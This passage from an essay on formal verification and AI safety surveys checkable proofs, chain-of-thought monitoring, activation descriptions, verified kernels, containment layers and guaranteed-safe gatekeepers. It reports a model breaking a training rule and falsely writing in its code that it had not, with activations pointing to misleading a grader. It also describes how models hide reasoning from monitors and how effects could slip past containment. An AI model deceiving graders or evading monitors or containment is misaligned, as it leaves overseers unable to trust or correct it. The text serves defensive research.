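Even if the share of skills a network exports grows with its capability, the number that remain inside it could grow too. If one network exports 20% of 100 skills, 80 remain. If a more capable one exports 60% of 1,000 skills, 400 remain, and these may well include the ones people would pay most for.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance from switching to verified software, because they think neural networks are special only in how they learn. This looks right for simple games, since every model's Python programs scored higher than the networks it wrote in the experiments with Breakout and two similar games. But for tasks like reading digits, current evidence suggests that the extracted program performs worse than the network, so a company that deployed only the program would lose customers to one that deployed the network. The plan therefore depends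 on rules or hardware that keep unverified rivals off the market.

### Answers that a weaker checker can verify

An AI can sometimes make a single answer checkable without passing on the skill that produced it. Suppose it claims that 5 is the greatest common divisor of 55 and 45, the largest number that divides both. It also supplies the numbers 5 and −4, which satisfy 5 × 45 − 4 × 55 = 5. Without any information about the AI, a checker can confirm that this equation holds and that 5 divides both 55 and 45. Any number that divides both must also divide 5 × 45 − 4 × 55, which is 5, so no larger number can divide both.

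In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues trained a small transformer, which they call a self-proving model, to prove its answers correct to a fixed checker. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the checker must reject false answers from every possible prover, however clever or hostile, while the model's ability to convince the checker is only measured on average. When the model fails to produce a valid proof, people go without an answer but don't accept a wrong one.

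The proof can also be interactive. A weak verifier asks a powerful prover partly random questions, and a false claim has only a small chance of passing. The standard definition gives the prover unlimited computing power, which no AI has. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) therefore uses "doubly-efficient" proofs, in which an honest prover also needs only a manageable amount of computation. All of these methods need the claim in exact mathematical form, so they work for claims about divisors but not for "this medical advice is sound".

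For claims that nobody can formalise, researchers train the checker as well. In a prover-verifier game, a helpful prover writes correct solutions, a sneaky one writes wrong solutions meant to look right, and a smaller model learns to tell them apart. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems in 2024. They found that when they trained a model purely to get the right answer, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging its solutions. Training for checkability made the solutions easier to judge but made the model somewhat less accurate, which they called the "legibility tax".

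Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose to avoid the tax by training one model only to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions in checkable form without changing the answer. That seems sensible for getting correct answers. However, a learned checker offers much less assurance than a fixed one, because it has been trained only against certain sneaky provers, and a more capable model may find a trick that none of them used. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, study when the outcome of such a game amounts to a valid proof system, but a guarantee about the ideal outcome does not show that training reached it.

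### Reading a model's written reasoning

Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers have other models read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. Unlike a proof, it is worth something only if it reflects what the model is actually doing. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions:

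- the model must need to write its reasoning down for complex tasks;
- the text must be in readable human language;
- it must match the computation the model performs;
- the monitor must catch the harmful behaviour that the text reveals;
- reading the text must catch more than watching actions alone.

The third condition already failed often in 2025. Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. A monitor can still be useful, since a model that leaves out a hint may still write plainly that it intends to delete the logs. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues for measuring the two properties separately for this reason.

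AI models have become harder to monitor in 2026. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models, and said that Astra could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, though still legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Developers can also make monitoring harder by accident, because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out and still act on them.

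This undercuts the hope that more capable systems will become more transparent by themselves. Astra seems to have less need to write out steps it can do internally, just as a person who can do long division in their head has less need to show the working. This doesn't refute Tegmark's conjecture, which is about what a network could export if asked.

### Models that describe internal activity

Researchers can train a model to describe activations directly, instead of relying on what the model being examined writes. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations, such as whether the examined model is hiding something. These oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests. They also tend to answer when they lack the information to answer correctly, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026)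 discusses.

The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe activations without being asked a question. Activations rebuilt from these descriptions scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy.

One description of Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggested that the model, halfway through a couplet, was planning to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. In about half of the attempts, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit" and usually ended on "mouse" or "house". So the description had captured something that affects what the model writes. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told during training not to use macros, but it used one and added a line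 to its code declaring that it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, which appeared nowhere in its written output.

Descriptions like these can suggest what to investigate, but they are poor evidence on their own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions contain false claims about the text the model is reading at a substantial rate, and that more training didn't reduce that rate. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and so are claims that recur over several words. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could check against the text itself, because nobody can look up what a model believes.

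The check by reconstruction doesn't settle the matter either, because two models could pass information in a private code that means something else, or nothing, to people. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The team now starts from a model already trained to write readable summaries. In its tests, paraphrasing a description or translating it into French makes the reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that the current versions don't rely heavily on such a code. The team thinks that enough further training would probably produce one.

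### An experiment that would bear on the conjecture

Goworek and colleagues' game experiments come closest to showing a trend so far. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, mostly failed to write good game-playing programs, but by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 wrote one that scored 580 at Breakout. However, these models worked from the game's source code, so the improvement may reflect better programming rather than better access to their own knowledge.

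A proper test would take a series of models of increasing ability and train each one on new skills, using private data so that no solution exists in public. Some skills would follow a hidden rule, and others, such as reading an invented script in many people's handwriting, would have no known rule. Each model would then have to write its skill as a program of limited length, without seeing the data again. The measure would be

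(program's score − chance) / (network's score − chance),

taken on fresh examples. On this scale Astra's digit networks would get about 46%, if the 97% from ordinary training stood in for what Astra itself can do. The same models without the extra training would attempt the same programs from a description of the task, to show how much comes from programming skill alone. A second AI with access to the parameters could also attempt the extraction, and a further step would count how many of the programs anyone could prove correct against a fixed specification.

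If the conjecture is right, the ratio should rise with ability for both kinds of skill, and by more than programming skill explains. If it rose only for skills with a hidden rule, Tegmark's plan could still produce rocket guidance and encryption software, but people who wanted a machine's judgement would still have to run the network.

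## Formally verified software around the AI

People who want a machine's judgement will have to run the network, and nobody can prove much about what it will output. But a network can't delete a file by itself. Its output goes to a containment layer, which calls the operating system to delete the file. Programmers write the containment layer and the operating system in ordinary programming languages, and each part has a known purpose. Researchers have been proving theorems about such software for decades, but until recently the work was so slow that hardly anyone paid for it.

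### A proved kernel and a proved compiler

The kernel, the core of an operating system, controls which programs can use which memory, files and devices, so a bug in it can undo every protection built on top of it. In 2009 Gerwin Klein, June Andronick and colleagues finished proving that seL4, a small kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, does only what their specification allows. The specification describes exactly what each request to the kernel should do. The proof rules out crashes, endless loops and writes past the end of a block of memory, whatever requests the kernel receives.

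Later proofs about seL4 are more relevant to containing an AI. A program running on seL4 can access only the things it holds a "capability" for, which is a token it can't forge. The team proved that no program can change data unless its capabilities allow it. If an AI agent runs as a program whose only capability is for a channel to the containment layer, no series of requests to the kernel will let it write to the disk directly. Whoever sets up the machine still has to assign the capabilities correctly.

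The first proof took about 20 person-years, including the tools, and ran to about 200,000 lines, or more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. It assumed that the hardware, the start-up code, a few hundred lines of assembly and the compiler were all correct. In 2013 another proof connected the C code to the machine instructions, which removed the need to assume that the compiler was correct. None of these proofs covers timing leaks, where one program learns a secret from how long another takes.

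CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, removes the same worry for other programs. Its theorem is roughly that if CompCert translates a program without reporting an error, everything the machine code visibly does is something the C program was allowed to do. The theorem applies only to programs whose behaviour the C language defines, which excludes any program that reads past the end of an array.

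CompCert's proof took about six person-years and 100,000 lines in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. There is good evidence that the effort was worthwhile. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported more than 325 bugs in C compilers, which they found using randomly generated programs. The few in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover. The team then tested a newer version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations.

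Bugs in verified software tend to turn up in the unproved parts. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing a verified version of the compression library zlib with random inputs, which exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs rely on. The unproved parts can also be very large. Slides from the Topos Institute put the trusted base of Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs, at about two million lines, counting its solver, the Rust compiler and the libraries.

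### Code that arrives with its own proof

seL4's users trust the people who built it to have run the proof checker. In the mid-1990s George Necula and Peter Lee, at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out how to accept code from someone you don't trust at all. They called it proof-carrying code. Suppose a computer lets outsiders supply small programs that inspect network packets, and a packet has *n* bytes, numbered from 0 to *n* − 1.

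1. The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as "read only bytes 0 to *n* − 1 of the packet, and write nothing".
2. The sender writes a program, compiles it to machine code and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The receiver's own software goes through the machine code and works out the exact statement that needs proving. For an instruction that reads byte *i*, it is "whenever the program gets here, 0 ≤ *i* < *n*".
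4. A proof checker confirms that the attached proof establishes this statement.
5. If the check succeeds, the receiver runs the program at full speed, with no further checks while it runs. Otherwise the receiver rejects it.

In step 3, the receiver works out the theorem from the code, so a sender can't substitute an easier one. If somebody alters the program on its way, the theorem changes too. The receiver then rejects the program unless the old proof still fits, in which case the altered program is still safe. The receiver has to trust the policy, the software for steps 3 and 4, and the machine, but doesn't need to know who sent the program.

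Linux's eBPF verifier also refuses any program it can't prove safe, but it has to find the proof itself. This makes it much more complicated than a proof checker, and the verifier itself hasn't been proved correct. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that AI-assisted searches found a new bug in it this year. Requiring senders to supply the proofs would allow a simpler verifier, but for most of the past 30 years few senders could afford to write them.

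### What AI has done to the cost

Vericoding means having an AI write both a program and a machine-checked proof that it meets a given specification. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc, Theodore Ehrenborg, Max Tegmark and colleagues tested language models on 12,504 specifications. Models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Rust (with Verus) and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of the routine reasoning to automatic solvers, while a model working in Lean has to write out more of the steps. The problems also differed between languages, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. On the narrower task of adding proofs to existing Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

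Most of these problems were small, and larger projects still needed an expert. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the software company Galois, found that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps by itself but needed a human "project manager" to guide it through the whole job.

By autumn 2026, AI could help verify an entire kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines that MIT uses for teaching. They started with only an idea and finished in 102 days. Even if both had worked on it full time, that would be under seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for a kernel of similar size. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, or 240 for each line of the kernel. It is much longer than seL4's, partly because it covers the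 hardware in far more detail. Rocq checks the proof, so nobody has to read it.

The theorem is about the bytes of the compiled kernel and a model of the processor they run on, which uses the open RISC-V design, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. It implies, for example, that if a user types "echo hello world", the system can only print "hello world" or one of a few listed errors in reply. To establish this, the proof has to cover memory, interrupts, disk access, eight processor cores working at once, and power cuts at any moment. While working on the proof, the two researchers found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel, and one in the official mathematical model of RISC-V.

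The theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't guarantee that it will print anything, so a machine that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich run the system to check that it answers. Their proof also doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another, which matters a good deal if one of the programs is an AI. The work took two leading specialists 102 days, and their prompts to the AI came to about three times the length of their paper. A company without such people is unlikely to match them yet.

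According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, a university team's AI tool verified the protocol behind the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500. A comparable job had taken three specialists five months.

### Proofs about 123 libraries

Kaashoek and Zeldovich studied one program closely. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which Zeldovich co-authored, describes the largest verification effort so far, carried out with Theorem, a verification company. It covered 123 open-source libraries that other people had already written, much of the code without proof in mind.

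Such a project normally stalls at the start because no one has written specifications for the libraries. But these libraries did have fuzz tests, short pieces of code that feed any given string of bytes to a library and check for errors. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests continuously on computer-generated inputs, but it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

Claude turned each fuzz test, which checks a program on a limited set of inputs, into a theorem about every input under 64 MB. The theorems cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls into a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that the program exits normally on any such input, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that a programmer has written into the code). If a test for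 a compression library asserts that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, the theorem covers that as well.

Claude then wrote the proofs about the compiled RISC-V instructions, and Rocq checked that they established the specifications. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), which is about 750,000 lines for each entry point and more than ten times the length of the Riemann proof.

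A proof attempt on a faulty program gets stuck, often at a point that shows where the fault is. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news agency's account of the study, reports several hundred hidden bugs. One was a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers mostly try small inputs under a memory limit, so years of testing could easily have missed it. Others included a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files, and a logic error that bypassed a restriction on loading files. Claude repaired bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected versions.

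Anthropic stresses that verified software can still have bugs, and that each guarantee holds only for the stated property, inputs and assumptions. The programs were single-threaded and self-contained, and ran in a mathematical model of Linux. Most servers use processors of other designs, so they run different machine code from that in the proofs. "Exits normally" is also a weak property, since an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it.

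Even this undemanding property would be valuable for containing an AI, though. A common way to break out of a program is to take control of it with a malformed file that overwrites its memory. This could happen in any library that a containment layer uses to read an AI's output. A proof that the library is memory-safe for all inputs rules out this attack there, however cunning the AI is.

Security experts see proofs as one priority among many. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND, drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and specialists in industry, government and research. It ranked "formal verification of security properties" ninth in importance, which covers mechanisms that provably stop an AI from taking specific dangerous actions, such as sending out data without permission. A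 system of detailed permissions for AI agents came third. One author co-founded a company that sells monitoring tools for AI agents. The paper discloses that some of its recommendations, including this one, could help that company, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether that interest had influenced the paper.

### A layer that holds whatever the AI does

Moon and Varshney have proved a theorem of this sort about PocketFlow, a minimal framework for AI agents. A framework is the ordinary software that takes a model's output, carries out the action it names and passes back the result. The proof represents the AI as a procedure with no body and assumes only that it returns an action of a fixed type. Programmers call this "havoc". The theorem therefore has to hold no matter which action of that type the AI picks or when.

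Here is a small example of how such a proof works. Suppose a layer accepts three kinds of action:

- Read(*path*), which returns the contents of a file;
- Write(*path*, *text*), which puts text into a file;
- Stop.

The rule is that the AI may write only to files in the folder /work. When the layer receives Write(*path*, *text*), it writes the file if *path* is in /work and otherwise does nothing. We want to prove that for every state *s* of the layer and every action *a*, the layer's next step obeys the rule. There are four cases. Read and Stop don't write anything. A Write to a path in /work is allowed, and a Write to any other path has no effect. Since every step obeys the rule, so does every sequence of steps, of any length.

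This argument holds whatever the AI is and however it chooses, so a superintelligence would be limited to the same three actions as a random number generator.

Rules can also depend on what has already happened. An AI might read a private file and then email its contents to someone, and if the layer checked each action separately, it would allow both. The layer can prevent this by recording whether the AI has read anything private and refusing to send any more email once it has. The proof then shows that this record is correct at the start and stays correct after every step. PocketFlow's theorem includes a simple condition of this kind, a limit on the number of steps. Its other two conditions are that the AI can read files only inside its workspace and use only tools on an approved list.

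A real layer has too many details for a four-case argument, so Moon and Varshney describe a much simpler abstract layer and prove that it never breaks the rule. They then prove that every step of the detailed layer matches a step of the simple one that starts from the same AI action, and that a detailed step obeys the rule if its match does. A forbidden step in the detailed layer would have no match, so the proof would fail. Dafny checks the proofs and translates the verified program into Python, the code that runs.

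### Where effects can slip past

The hardest part of the small example is the phrase "*path* is in /work". Someone might write it as "*path* begins with /work/". But in most operating systems, two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so /work/../home/diary passes this test but leads to a diary in another folder. The AI could then delete the diary even though the proof was valid. Resolving the dots first fixes this, but a link inside /work could still point elsewhere. A layer that let the AI choose only from ten numbered files that the layer itself had created would be much easier to get right.

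Moon and Varshney make the same point about actions in general. The guarantee is strong if the AI is limited to a narrow set of actions, but nearly worthless if one of them is "run this command", because the AI can do almost anything with it. But running commands is a large part of what makes AI agents useful to programmers.

The theorem also assumes that every effect the AI can have on the outside world passes through the layer, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. If the agent's process has its own network connection, the AI can send data without going through the layer. The theorem would still hold, but it wouldn't prevent this. Bugs underneath the layer can also let the AI bypass it. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and let ordinary users gain full control of a machine. They recommend putting a sandbox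 around the whole process to limit the damage from such bugs, though the sandboxes in common use aren't verified either.

The xv6 proof suggests a way to do better. It shows that an unknown, unverified program run inside the kernel's own sandbox can't change any files except those already open when it started. This would even allow "run this command", at least for commands that don't need to save anything. A containment layer proved down to its machine code, on a kernel proved the same way, would remove the need to trust Python and Linux, but not the hardware. The sandboxed program in xv6 can still print anything to the screen, though, and the theorem doesn't cover who reads it.

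That is also why a proof of this kind can't establish that an AI is truthful. If an AI writes "all tests passed" to a report in /work, the layer can check the folder and the text, but not whether the sentence is true. It can check some claims by other means. For example, if the layer runs the tests itself and records the result, it can mark the work as "passed" only when the record agrees. This works for a field with two possible values, but an AI can mislead in many other ways in a paragraph of free text. The AI could also put a harmful program in /work without breaking the layer's rules, and leave it for a person to run.

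### From checking proofs to checking specifications

A common objection to formal verification is that it only moves the work, from checking programs to checking proofs and now to checking specifications. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that somebody has to write down what an application should do before an AI can prove that it does it, and that designers can't anticipate everything real users will do. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes using Claude to formalise in Lean the main theorems from 30 pages of new cryptographic arguments. Dalal considers the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but no substitute for a thorough peer review.

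Anthropic's experiments on logic bugs give a rough idea of how much a good specification helps. In a logic bug, a program breaks one of its own rules, often an unwritten one. Help Net Security reports that researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 code containing 21 known logic bugs and asked it to reason through a correctness proof in ordinary language. It found all 21 when they also supplied the rule, but only eight when it had to work out the rule from the code. The comparison overstates the benefit of a specification a little, because a rule chosen because the code breaks it is also a hint about where to look.

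AI now writes many of the specifications too. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested Claude Code on CLEVER, a benchmark that asks for a formal specification to match a description in English. The researchers considered its specifications arguably valid for 98.8% of the problems, but those for only 81.3% also passed the benchmark's own scoring. The difference shows that it can be unclear whether a specification is right, even for short exercises with a reference answer.

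Andronick and Klein, who now run the verification company Proofcraft, have warned that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security, Inc. Russia reports. Few people have more experience of what a specification can miss. Will Wilson has a commercial interest in testing, since he runs the testing company Antithesis, but the faults he describes were real. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found further faults in the verified code.

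One reply is to let AI write the proofs and keep people in charge of the specifications. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, applied this approach to part of a widely used decompression library. Over 1,595 sessions on the library's main decoding function, AI agents wrote the proofs, Rocq checked them, and a person had to approve any change to a specification. That much supervision seems right for a library this important, but few projects will get it.

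Another reply is that people don't have to read most of the specifications. A large proof may have thousands, one for each part of the program. Claude helped write these intermediate specifications in the xv6 project. If one of them is wrong, either the final theorem can't be proved from it or the mistake doesn't affect that theorem. Anyone relying on the result has to understand only the final theorem and the model of the machine.

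A specification can also be much simpler than the program it describes. Slides from Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation give an example from a cryptography library written in Rust. One function does arithmetic on very large numbers, each stored in five pieces. Its code is so heavily optimised for speed that it is hard to see whether it is correct. Its specification in Lean has three conditions, which a mathematician could check in minutes: the output equals the input apart from a multiple of a fixed prime *p*, the output is below a stated limit, and so is each of its pieces.

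Where no such formula exists, developers may be able to derive the specification from something people already rely on, as Anthropic and Theorem did with fuzz tests. Theorem's *lf-lean* does this for translation by taking a program in Rocq and automatically generating the theorem that any correct version in Lean must satisfy. Theorem argues that much of software development is similar, because new features are often old ones rearranged, and their specifications follow from the old specifications. However, a faithful translation also reproduces any errors in the original program.

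Moon and Varshney tried to make AI-written specifications safer by hiding the program from the model that writes them. A model that can see the program may simply describe what the program does, and then the proof is bound to succeed. They also tested each proof by removing its key assumptions or planting a mistake in it. If the proof still succeeds, the specification can't require much.

These tests caught some kinds of bad specification but missed an important one. In one run without the barrier, the standard safety rule included a record of the files the AI read, but this agent got its information another way, so the model writing the specification left the record empty. "Every file on record is inside the workspace" was then true because no files were on record, and the result passed every test. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each record can contain something. This would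 catch that mistake, but not the omission of a rule, since that doesn't make any proof fail.

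## Specifying safety in the physical world

A proof might show that a waterworks' software sends the command "open the inlet" only when the gauge in the tank reads below two metres. This doesn't establish that the tank will never overflow, because the gauge may be stuck or the inlet may jam open, and neither fault appears in the code. Proving that the tank won't overflow also requires a world model, a mathematical description of the environment that predicts the effects of the software's commands. For the tank, the model would have to include how fast water can flow in, how long the inlet takes to close and how inaccurate the gauge can be.

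*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out a general plan for AI safety based on such models. Dalrymple and Skalse wrote it with colleagues including Tegmark, Omohundro and Yoshua Bengio.

### A bound that holds in every model

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" defines a "guaranteed safe" system as one that has a world model, a safety specification that describes which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier produces a certificate that other people can check, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

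Engineers can put probabilities on some of what they don't know. Records may show, for example, that a type of brake fails once in ten million stops. But nobody has a defensible probability for how drivers will behave around a vehicle that doesn't exist yet. The plan allows for this by using a whole set of models, *M*, each with its own probabilities. If *π* is the policy, meaning the rule by which the AI chooses its actions, the guarantee can take the form

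for every model *m* in *M*, P*ₘ*(harm under *π*) ≤ *ε*,

where *ε* is the highest acceptable probability of harm. Suppose three models put the yearly chance of a serious accident at one in 10 million, one in 2 million and one in 500,000. The guarantee holds if *ε* is one in 100,000. It fails if *ε* is one in a million, even if most experts find the third model far-fetched. Adding models makes the bound harder to meet, and if *M* leaves out the way the world really works, the bound may mean nothing.

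Dalrymple's group wants *ε* to reflect society's view of acceptable risk, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and should err towards overestimating the danger where it can't be exact.

Besides proofs and reliable upper bounds, Dalrymple and colleagues count some weaker results as "guarantees", including an estimate of the bound that approaches the right value as the computer runs for longer. Such an estimate could be badly wrong when someone relies on it.

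They argue against relying on tests because every test result depends on assumptions about the world. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without trouble, but other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for understanding what one builds, but bridge engineers achieved this with approximate models, tests and generous safety margins, and with very little formal proof.

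### Passing and blocking actions

A gatekeeper applies the bound while the AI is running. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* describes it as an intermediary between people and a potentially dangerous system that lets only provably safe actions through. It resembles a containment layer with a world model added, and could work like this:

1. The AI proposes an action, with a certificate that the bound will still hold if the action goes ahead.
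2. A small checker compares the certificate with the world model, the specification and the latest sensor readings.
3. If the certificate is valid, the gatekeeper carries out the action.
4. If not, a simpler backup controller takes over, which engineers have already proved safe.

The backup matters because blocking an action can also do harm. A gatekeeper that refused every command to a power grid would soon cause a blackout. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan for a British research programme, suggests specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened without the AI's action.

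Small risks add up over many actions, so the certificate has to cover the whole run. One way to do this is to find a risk score that is never negative, is at least 1 in every disastrous state, and on average never rises from one step to the next. Mathematicians call this a supermartingale. If the score starts at 0.0001, the chance of ever reaching a disaster is at most 0.0001. To see why, imagine stopping the system at its first disaster. The average final score is then at least the probability of disaster and at most the starting score.

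### A car that always keeps room to stop

A barrier certificate does the same job without probabilities. It is a function *B* of the system's state with three properties:

- *B* is zero or more in every starting state;
- *B* is negative in every unsafe state;
- while the controller is running, *B* never goes from zero or more to below zero.

A system with such a function can never reach an unsafe state.

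Take a car travelling at *v* metres per second towards a stationary obstacle *d* metres away. If its brakes slow it by at least *b* metres per second every second, it can stop within *v*²/(2*b*) metres. Let

*B* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*),

which is the room left over after an emergency stop. A crash means that *d* has fallen below zero, so *B* is negative too. When the car brakes at exactly *b*, the distance to the obstacle and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so *B* stays the same. Harder braking increases it.

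If an AI drives the car, a gatekeeper can check its proposals every half-second. Suppose the car is doing 20 metres per second, *b* is 5, and the AI proposes to accelerate by 2 metres per second every second. By the next check, the car would have covered 10.25 metres and reached 21 metres per second, from which it needs 44.1 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 60 metres away, 49.75 metres would remain, so the gatekeeper passes the action. If it is 50 metres away, only 39.75 would remain, so the gatekeeper blocks the action and brakes instead. The car can still stop in time because it needs only 40 metres from its present speed. The gatekeeper only needs to check the predicted value of *B* at the end of the half-second, because *B* falls steadily while the car accelerates.

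*B* is therefore zero or more after every step, whatever the AI proposes. The checker only has to do a few lines of arithmetic, and nobody has to understand how the AI works.

The weak point is *b*. On a wet road the brakes might manage only 3, and stopping from the same speed would take about 67 metres. The set *M* can include wet roads if the gatekeeper always assumes the lower value. On ice, *b* might be 1 and the stopping distance 200 metres. Including ice in *M* would force the car to leave a 200-metre gap even in summer, but without ice in *M* the proof doesn't cover icy roads. A sensor that detects ice would help, but it would then be part of the trusted base. The proof also assumes that the car detects the obstacle in time. If a child steps out ten metres ahead, *B* is already negative and no controller can meet the guarantee.

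Real systems have more variables, and writing *B* by hand soon becomes impractical. Ammann proposes training a neural network to serve as the certificate, since checking a certificate can take far less computation than finding one. The checker must still prove that this network has the required properties. Existing verifiers can do this for small networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. A national power grid has far more variables, and Ammann acknowledges that an ordinary proof that a neural controller keeps the grid stable may be infeasible.

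### Hardware that waits for a proof

A gatekeeper doesn't help if the operator can unplug it and connect the AI directly to the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro try to prevent this with provable contracts, which put the check inside secure hardware. For example, a DNA synthesiser could be built to run only when it receives a signal that only a particular chip can produce, using a secret key. The chip produces the signal after checking a proof that the order meets the rules. If its sensors detect tampering, it erases the key, and the synthesiser can no longer run. The protection depends on whether the hardware can really resist tampering this well.

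Omohundro also sees provable contracts as a way to bind several parties at once. Countries could agree to limits that their own machines enforce, and a network of sensors could report violations while provably transmitting no other data.

Tegmark wants these proofs to show that the laws of physics make the harm impossible, because no AI can break those laws, however intelligent. But an AI doesn't have to break them if it can find a physical effect that the designers' model left out. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an effect in many memory chips where repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows, although no program wrote to them. A proof that treats memory as a table of stored bits doesn't cover this. Omohundro proposes extending the model to the electromagnetism and materials of the chip, which would close that gap but make the proofs much harder.

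### Why nobody can prove a DNA sequence harmless

The protection a provable contract gives depends on the rule it enforces. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Suppose the rule is that no order may contain a long stretch of any genome on a list. A short program can enforce this by comparing strings of letters, and an AI could probably prove that program correct today. But a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list would pass.

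A rule that the product must be harmless to people would cover everything, but it requires a model of people. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to keep the risk from any DNA or RNA sequence below a conservative bound. Andrew Dickson, whose 2024 essay is one of the most detailed criticisms of the whole approach, compares this goal with the science of the time, citing a 2022 simulation of 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complicated, and a virus may take years to do its damage.

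The simulation would also need the body's starting state. Dickson's example is a project in which Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a whole brain would produce 1.4 million petabytes, and brains and bodies differ from person to person. The car's starting state is two numbers that sensors can measure, but nobody knows which numbers a barrier certificate for the human body would need.

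Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, makes the same point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and estimates the shortfall at roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Cautious designers could block every sequence that nobody has shown to be safe. Hatfield-Dodds challenges others to write a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without also blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for work on preventing engineered pandemics. No one in the discussion offered such a specification.

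Medicine relies on trials rather than such proofs. If 30,000 volunteers take a vaccine and none has a particular serious reaction, regulators can reasonably conclude that the reaction is rare, but this is an estimate from a sample. Regulators can learn little from it about effects that appear after 20 years, and nobody could ethically run such a trial on a genetic sequence that might start a pandemic.

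Dickson's objection is therefore much stronger against the broad rule than against the narrow one. Proving that a synthesiser will not make any pathogen on a list of known ones does not require simulating a human body, and such a synthesiser would still be useful.

### Replies to the critics

Hatfield-Dodds objects to world models in general because "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong. Dickson illustrates the gap with the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers formally verified that certain faults in the onboard software would not occur. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave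 about four-fifths of the risk.

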